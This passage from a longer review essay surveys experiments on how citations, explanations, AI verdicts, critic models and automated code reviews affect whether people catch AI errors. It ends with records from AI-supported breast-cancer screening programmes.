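Both experiments measured trust much more than whether people caught errors. In the random-citation experiment, participants asked whatever they liked and nobody checked the answers for accuracy, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra trust led anyone to accept a false one. Warren and colleagues' much larger experiment had a similar limitation. They showed 5,151 American adults one example conversation each, about gardening, maths or medicine, with source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither. These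 indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. The differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, but an analyst who signs off on a report may never learn that.

### Sources and the acceptance of wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted false answers. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional AI called Theta. The response came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three clickable sources, both, or neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the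 sources but were asked not to search the web themselves, and they were not told which answers were right.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who accepted a right answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| People who accepted a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Minutes spent when the AI was wrong | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Confidence in own final answer when the AI was wrong (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
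| Rating of the AI's justification when it was wrong (1–7) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised the share of wrong answers that people caught from 22% to 32%. When answers had neither explanations nor sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

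Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the comparison closest to ordinary use is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. In that comparison, the error detection rate rose from 17% to 23% when sources were added. This gain is smaller, and people still caught errors only slightly more often than with the bare answer.

Whether to drop the explanation depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would accept 6.8 wrong answers per 100 questions with sources alone and 7.7 with sources and an explanation. But with the explanation they would also reject fewer right answers, and the share of questions they answered correctly would rise from 69% to 74%.

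The last two rows of the table suggest that these results mostly don't contradict the experiments on trust, even though they seem to. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources led more people to reject its answer, but it also made people more confident in their final answers and more impressed by the AI's justification. With ratings alone, Kim and colleagues might have concluded that sources create undeserved trust.

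The quality of the sources also differed. Kim and colleagues took theirs from the search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. A person who opened one had a fair chance of finding the right answer, whereas a random link could at best show that the citation was bad. Fake or irrelevant sources might therefore have led people to accept more wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The task also mattered, because their participants had to submit an answer and were allowed to check it only through the links.

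Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that sources and explanations have different effects because sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding, and note that most studies record only whether people relied on the AI, so researchers must often guess at the steps in between.

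Kim and colleagues recorded whether participants clicked on the sources. People opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had sources. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any and 19.5% when the answer had none.

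Even after opening a source, people gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, perhaps because they skimmed it or opened one of the three that didn't settle the question. A little under half of the total improvement came from cases where participants opened no source. The web address alone may sometimes be a clue, but people who left sources closed may also have differed in other ways. Because participants chose whether to click, these comparisons can't show how much clicking itself helped.

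Participants' comments suggest two ways of using sources. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources, which requires checking the answer against them. Twenty-nine said they had rejected answers that had no sources. The second approach helps only if correct answers are more likely to have citations, but audits of commercial chatbots, such as *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), have found that how often a model cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. If a product cites something for every claim, these readers also lose the warning sign they relied on.

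People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Readers can notice a contradiction like this without clicking on anything, but with only three examples, something else about those questions might explain the difference.

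In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset, with citations that linked to the analysis steps and results behind each claim instead of to web pages. Participants rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with no explanation. The citations may have improved even the ratings because the evidence bore directly on each claim.

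### Doctors who read the cited passages

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages on screen, with the sentences relevant to the question highlighted. They had to mark each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

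The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts can also be split by whether CORA was right.

| | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
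| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians did clearly worse after seeing its answer than they had alone. They still gained overall because CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, but even with its answers they did worse than CORA itself. If the same pattern held for a weaker system, seeing its answers would help overall as long as it was right more than about 53% of the time.

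The most striking result concerns the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician judged that a citation supported CORA | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for the AI's wrong answer almost always kept their own answer. Those who thought a citation supported the wrong answer gave up a right one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage that is on topic but does not establish the answer may be more dangerous than no passage, because it makes a wrong answer look verified.

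It was reasonable for the physicians to give weight to perceived support, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support, and 66% of the time when they didn't. It may also have been reasonable for the pathologists to defer to their AI.

The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. A more serious problem is that the support ratings were not randomly assigned. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already partly convinced may have been more inclined to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues reminded them at every rating to judge the support separately from whether the answer was right, but people may not be able to do that. Physicians often disagreed about whether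 the same passage was supportive, so the ratings depended on the reader as well as the text.

No physician saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show that citations led anyone to abandon a right answer they would have kept after seeing CORA's answer alone. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with CORA. In six of the 23 changes from right to wrong, CORA must have agreed with the physician's original answer. Chanda and colleagues propose a more conclusive experiment, in which both right and wrong answers are shown with supporting evidence, evidence that is merely on topic, contradictory evidence or no evidence.

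Chanda and colleagues also suggest that unreliable citations reduce physicians' scrutiny. Their study did not measure this, because all participants had to rate every passage before moving on. If the effect is real, it resembles strong automation bias, and making readers open their sources would not prevent it. The physicians needed to notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. One design that Chanda and colleagues suggest might help them do this: a label that distinguishes passages that prove the answer from those that only share its topic.

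### How often people open sources

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Of these, 95% said they verified responses some of the time, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online for more information and reviewing the AI's sources.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates asked nine AI systems questions and judged the accuracy of each answer. The instructions did not mention the references. The students used references most often on ChatGPT, where they pointed at them about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but they rarely checked references even though their task was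 to judge accuracy.

How often people click links also depends on what else is on the screen. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could open links in the answer or use a Google search panel beside it. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each.

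| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, own questions | Pointing at a citation | 10% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT | Clicking on a reference | 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opening a source | 26% |
| Kim and colleagues, 16 people thinking aloud | Opening a source | 64% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, answer only | Opening a link | 56% |
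| Villavicencio and colleagues, diagram of arguments | Opening a link | 32% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, but they vary too widely to support a single rate at which people check citations. People opened far more sources when they had to describe their thoughts aloud than when they did a similar task online. The medical questions may have encouraged care, and the search panel was a constant reminder that people could check. Low click rates can also understate checking, since someone may look up a claim elsewhere without clicking the links. On the other hand, everyone in these studies knew they were taking part in research, which may have made them check more. Chat logs from ordinary use can reduce this problem.

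The diagram led people to open fewer links and search less often. They searched in 25% of cases, compared with 34% for the group that saw only the answer. They were also less confident in their own answers, which might have made them check more. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information. Like an explanation, the diagram may have made the answer feel complete.

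The group with the diagram still answered about as accurately as the group that saw only the answer (64.6% correct, compared with 65.7%), and both groups accepted about half of the wrong answers. A study of this size could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Still, link opening fell by more than 40% with no visible rise in accepted errors, which suggests that people had not been catching many errors by opening links. Villavicencio and colleagues mention a participant who described verifying carefully and felt very confident, but was right half of the time. Alternatively, the figures in the diagram may have been useful enough to make up for some of the lost checking.

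Highlighting uncertain words, by contrast, did not significantly change how often people opened links or searched, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, so a display meant to encourage doubt seems to have made people more accepting. How often people click is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they are missing more errors.

The time it takes to reach the evidence probably matters as well. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about a video with an AI's help. When the AI gave a false but plausible answer, up to 51.3% of participants accepted it, typically without checking the video. The rate was highest in the group with the long video, where finding the relevant moment would have taken the most effort. This group was about as confident as the others, at about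 4.5 out of 5. Lijo's model predicts less checking when each error takes longer to find, because checking is then worthwhile less often.

Designers can also show the evidence alongside the claim. The interviewees in Warren and colleagues' study preferred excerpts from a source to bare links, because excerpts took less effort to check. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tests a more elaborate version, in which a citation expands in place to show the relevant excerpt, and the excerpt's own citations expand to show the evidence behind it. In a laboratory study, people who used it to revise AI-written claims produced substantially better revisions than people who could ask a chatbot about the papers, with about the same effort. Both groups could examine the sources, so the improvement came from easier access to the evidence.

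## Experiments on showing reviewers an AI verdict, explanation or critique

A citation leaves readers to decide whether the source supports the claim. Some systems go further, using a second automated step to add a comment on the output before a person judges it. The comment may be a verdict alone, such as "accurate" beside a sentence, or a verdict with reasons, as in a written critique. It may also be evidence without a verdict, such as relevant quotes from web pages.

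Like citations, comments remove no errors themselves, so they help only if reviewers catch a larger share of errors with them than without.

### Critic models

AI companies pay people to grade model output and use the grades to train new models. As models improve, graders find it harder to spot mistakes, so researchers built critics, models that point out flaws in another model's work. The best known is CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also invented problems. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

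A critique mixes evidence, reasoning and a verdict, so these results could not show which of them helps. Later experiments showed people each part separately and split the results by whether the AI was right or wrong. The split matters because an average can hide a large loss in the cases where the AI was wrong.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people checked factual claims. Retrieved passages and AI explanations both made people more accurate on average, and explanations were faster to use. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help.

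### An explanation in place of the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a table that a model had filled in from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. The table gave five answers for each article, such as where the study took place and what it found. The researchers ensured that about 30% of the answers people saw were plausible but wrong. In one, "camera traps" became drones with thermal-imaging cameras.

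The participants, 162 Americans recruited online, marked each answer right or wrong. A third could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest saw a model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
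| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two estimated rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues report that the explanation group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups.

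In a table of 100 answers, reviewers would miss about 18 errors with explanations, compared with 8 with the full article and 6 with passages. The explanation group partly made up for this by rejecting almost no right answers, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Judged by overall accuracy alone, explanations therefore seem to save 20 seconds an answer with little loss of accuracy. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest overall accuracy but still missed more than twice as many errors as the group with the full article.

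The explanations were not a fair test of a good verifier, because Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify each answer. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the same model had extracted the answers and written the explanations. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations, but a verifier that was free to disagree would probably have done so more often. The experiment shows what can happen when people believe an AI has checked an answer that it was asked to justify.

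The lower detection rate may not reflect carelessness either. People in the explanation group could not open the article, and the analysis included only articles for which they had opened at least four of the five explanations. They had used the help they were given, but it often contained nothing that contradicted the answer. People who saw the passages instead of the article caught at least as many errors as people who had the whole text, so reading less did not reduce detection when the text came from the source.

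The three groups were about equally accurate at judging short facts, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. People with passages were also somewhat less accurate, though not significantly so. Their three paragraphs could omit something that a summary depends on, and they accepted fewer of these answers, perhaps because they rejected what they could not confirm.

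People's trust in the AI that had written the answers rose, though they did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the passages. A favorable verdict from a second model can therefore increase readers' trust in the first, even when they have no special confidence in the second.

### Evidence compared with verdicts

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a larger comparison. People judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and could search the web. An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. A program confirmed that the quotes matched the search results word for word.

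The fact-checker agreed with trained human raters on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for ordinary participants. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better without it. Jain and colleagues used these 280 sentences to compare ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

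| What people saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasons and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row. It means that when the AI was wrong, its full output led people to the wrong conclusion more than half the time, although they got most of these cases right without help. This happened despite several on-screen warnings that the output could be misleading.

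A verdict alone had a milder effect. It helped people when it was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was lower than without help, but not significantly. The loss was significant when the verdict came with a confidence score. That doesn't prove the score made things worse, because the two losses may not differ. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that a confidence score will make people appropriately cautious.

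The evidence that a wrong verdict with reasons does harm is strong (p < 0.001), and Jain and colleagues found the same harm in a separate group who could earn a bonus for accuracy. The evidence that quotes help is weaker, because the gain over no help had a p-value of 0.023 and was one of nine such comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong.

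Which display is better also depends on how often the verdict is right. On these figures, the full output beats no help if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and beats quotes alone if it is right more than about 74% of the time. This assumes that people would respond the same way to easier sentences. An organisation that shows reviewers only the doubtful cases should therefore hide the verdict. One that has them review everything might get more correct judgements by showing it, although reviewers would still accept more of the AI's errors.

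Accuracy in this study combines two kinds of mistake: approving a false sentence and rejecting a true one. The results therefore show how often raters followed a wrong verdict, but not exactly how many false sentences they would have approved.

In a later round, participants with more practice judged the same difficult sentences correctly 74.1% of the time without help. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. This fits the prediction that an automated check can do more harm to careful reviewers than to less careful ones.

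Jain and colleagues also tried using the fact-checker as a filter. They accepted its verdict when it was confident. For the other 280 sentences, they used a majority vote among people who had seen the quotes. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, better than the fact-checker alone (87.7%) or the same filter with unaided people (89.3%). But the people who saw the quotes were more practised, which may explain part of their advantage over the unaided people. In the later round, the filter did about equally well with and without quotes.

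The filter reduced the number of wrong labels from about 236 to 167. About 125 of the remaining errors were on sentences that nobody reviewed because the fact-checker was confident, so better displays could not have helped reviewers catch them.

### Arguments for wrong answers

People may trust a persuasive argument less if they also see the case against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four hard two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the question with a language model and answered again. The model's answers, which the researchers had obtained beforehand, were right on three of the four questions. Before the discussion, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

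Accuracy rose from 55% before the discussion to 71% after it, slightly below the 75% that people would have scored by always following the model's original answer. When that answer was wrong, people still reached the right one in 72 of 192 cases (38%). In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or did both.

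Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did improve accuracy on questions where the model's original answer was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general. This made their stated probabilities less accurate on average, because the model was usually right.

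The DeepMind study included a similar display, with one AI-written argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. People who saw both agreed with the AI's wrong verdicts no more often than unaided people did, but they were also no more accurate when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues point out that this display contained twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have ignored it.

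Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from accepting the AI's correct suggestions, though showing two answers did not make people worse at overruling it.

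In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more opportunity to check the AI's answers. They paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an AI answer with its reasoning, then researched it online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. They were told that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of research questions that the same AI had written to help them test its answer.

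People who had the lists answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people who had only the AI's answer. The difference was not significant overall, though the lists seemed to lower accuracy slightly in the first of two waves of participants. Expert reviewers thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. The researchers had hoped the lists would direct people to weak points, but a poor list can use up time that a person would have spent following a better lead.

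After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were about as accurate as someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it. They also became more confident in the AI's answers as they researched, even when those answers were wrong. In the second wave, this happened despite a bonus of $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Most of the claims in a wrong answer may be true, so a search can confirm several of them without revealing the mistake. The doctors who gave up a correct answer after reading a passage on the right topic may have made the same kind of error.

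Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored below 60%. Seeing the AI's answer may bring both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's accuracy. Ten people are too few to establish this, and they were not part of the randomised comparison.

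An earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 found that people who consulted a language model did better than both the model alone and people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise followed the model. This strategy works only as long as people know things that the model does not.

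### Code reviews

Programmers often review one another's code before it goes into use, and many now receive an automated review first. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects what they find. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from poor documentation to faulty logic, and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or add to. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but told them was automated.

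| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the supplied review | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems kept from the supplied review (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

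Developers who started from GPT-4's review found about 4.7 issues per review that it had not flagged. But few of these were planted problems, which independent developers rated as the most serious. For example, GPT-4 missed a planted bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. GPT-4's additional findings were mostly minor, such as a request for more comments in code that was already clear.

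This is close to the break-even case. GPT-4's review missed 58% of the planted problems. To finish with 50% of all the problems found, developers needed to catch only about 14% of the ones GPT-4 missed, compared with the half they found working alone. If they had still found half of the missed problems, the total would have been 71%. The calculation is rough, because it mixes averages and medians and assumes that developers kept every planted problem GPT-4 had flagged. The problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. With only 24 reviews in each group, a moderate gain or loss could easily have gone undetected.

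Starting from an automated review did not save developers time. They took longer on average with one, though the differences were not statistically significant, and confidence was about the same in all three groups. Even developers given the complete review added more than five problems of their own on average. They seem to have kept looking for problems, but the supplied comments influenced where they looked.

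Reviews that started from the same comments also tended to concentrate on the same lines. A second human reviewer may therefore add less if both reviewers have read the same automated review, because they are more likely to miss the same problems. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example from scientific publishing. Four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One reviewed paper can't establish a pattern, and some of the original disagreement may have been noise.

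Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without seeing earlier review comments. The comments helped reviewers find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. An automated review may therefore help people find problems similar to the ones it flags, but do little to help them find others.

Current models are far better than GPT-4 and would flag more of the planted problems, leaving fewer for developers to miss. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of newer review systems, still cites the same findings as a warning against trusting automated reviews too much.

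### Checking time and the number of checks

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, passages and explanations both saved time. Explanations greatly lowered the detection rate, while passages did not. In the DeepMind study, every display seemed to increase the time per sentence, including the ones that misled people. The effects on time probably differ because the AI's help replaced the source in the first experiment and added to people's own web searches in the second. So people shown a verdict with reasons can miss more errors without any visible drop in effort, and people shown passages can check faster without missing more.

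Evidence without a verdict has the better record on errors. It did not significantly lower the detection rate in Irons and colleagues' experiment, or people's accuracy in the DeepMind study when the AI was wrong. It also improved accuracy in the 2023 experiment on factual claims and among the less practised participants in the DeepMind study, though not among the more practised ones. A verdict alone falls in between, though only the DeepMind study, among these experiments, isolated it. The mammogram experiments also give reason for caution about verdicts alone, because people missed more unflagged cancers when the software added an explicit all-clear.

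None of these experiments varied how many automated checks the output had passed. They compared one kind of help with another, or with none, so they cannot show whether people examine the output less carefully after three checks than after one.

The nearest equivalent is *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), by Lu, Wang and Yin. People were given an AI's recommendation to help them decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, and some also saw a second opinion. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion came from another person. In the second, with 516, the researchers said it came from either another person or another AI model. In both, people with a second opinion accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Whether they thought the second opinion came from a person or an AI made little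 difference.

The second opinions were visible and sometimes contradicted the first, and the effect was stronger when they disagreed more often. The result therefore may not mean that adding a check in itself makes people more sceptical. In a layered system that delivers only output passed by every check, the reader sees no disagreement. An experiment on layers would have to show people the same output with one, two or more passing verdicts and count the errors they caught.

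## Records from screening programmes, chat logs and software projects

Records of ordinary work are much less artificial than short experiments, and some cover hundreds of thousands of decisions. But people often choose when to use an automated check, so a difference between checked and unchecked work may have a cause other than the check. The best records come from breast-cancer screening, where radiologists already work with AI and later tests show which women had cancer. In screening, an escaped error is a cancer that nobody notices on the scan.

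### Scans that software tagged as normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In this study, known as PRAIM, each radiologist could choose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI support.

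The AI tagged 57% of the scans as normal, and the tag appeared in the list of scans waiting to be read. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these without help, and the viewing software raised an alert only if the radiologist had found nothing suspicious. The tag resembles a "verified" label on an AI report, while the alert resembles a critique that arrives after readers have formed their own view.

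Radiologists using the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds on those with an alert. Reading times couldn't be recorded without the AI viewer, so these figures can't show that the tag made anyone read faster. The software tagged the scans it rated least suspicious, which radiologists might have read quickly anyway. But the viewer did encourage speed, because it had a tab that showed only scans tagged normal, one after another. Radiologists using this tab would see hardly any cancers, so the low-prevalence effect might be strong.

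Spending less time on these scans was also sensible. Among women whose scans at least one radiologist read in the AI viewer, screening found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 with a normal tag. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, one radiologist would need to read normal-tagged scans for about 84 hours for each cancer found. The other scans took 67 seconds on average, which works out to about 70 minutes for each cancer found.

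Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while recalling about the same share of women. These figures include a large adjustment. The unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, because the AI group contained more of the easy scans. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for scans the software had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software could enlarge all four images at once, which the AI viewer could not do at first. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the scans by who had read them and whether they had been tagged as normal. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI software.

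Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. This is an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never would. Finding more of these cancers may lead to unnecessary treatment, so the increase in cancers found probably overstates the benefit to patients.

### What the normal tag may have cost

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many cancers the tag led radiologists to miss. The software also assessed the scans of women whose radiologists didn't use the AI viewer, so scans with the same tag can be compared with and without the viewer. The percentages and rates below are calculated directly from those counts, without the weighting that Eisemann and colleagues applied to their main results.

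| Scans that the software tagged as normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers confirmed | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers confirmed per 100,000 | 12.9 | 23.3 |

The first group's radiologists found 20 cancers among the tagged scans, but would have found about 36 at the second group's rate. The tag may have led them to miss about 16. The counts are so small that, allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about zero to 33.

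The groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to missed cancers. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged scan might have switched to the usual software for a closer look. If the other radiologist was also using the usual software, the scan would then count in the second group, and radiologists in the first group would seem to have missed a cancer. Other features of the study could hide misses. Some radiologists in the second group had already seen the tag in the list. For 59% of the women in the whole AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other could still catch cancers that the one using it had missed.

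Radiologists sent about the same share of tagged scans to consensus conferences, which also counts against carelessness as a simple explanation. If the tag had made them dismiss suspicious shapes, we would expect them to have sent fewer. In the unadjusted counts, recalls were slightly more common with the AI viewer. This doesn't support Eisemann and colleagues' suggestion that the tag may reduce needless recalls by making radiologists more willing to accept a scan as normal.

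Radiologists in the AI group found 204 cancers after accepting an alert. An alert means only that one radiologist had passed the scan, and the other might have reported it, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far in writing that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. But if the tag led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the other radiologists would have had to catch 188 of the 204, or 92%, for the alerts to bring no net gain. Even if it led them to miss 33, the others would have had to catch 84%. That is unlikely for cancers that a trained colleague had just missed.

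On these figures, the AI very probably helped radiologists find more cancers than it led them to miss. But the benefit came from the alerts, and the tag by itself may have done some harm. A product that only tagged scans as normal, and still had people read them all, would have carried the same possible harm without helping to find the 204 cancers. It would still have saved time, which a screening programme short of radiologists could use for other scans.

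### Cancers that appear after a normal result

PRAIM counted the cancers that radiologists found, but not the ones that everybody missed. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and only later follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer. Screening programmes usually measure missed cancers by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next scheduled screening. Some interval cancers are new and were not visible on the scan, but a less careful programme should have more interval cancers overall.

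*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports this measure for MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

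| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly given a normal result (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

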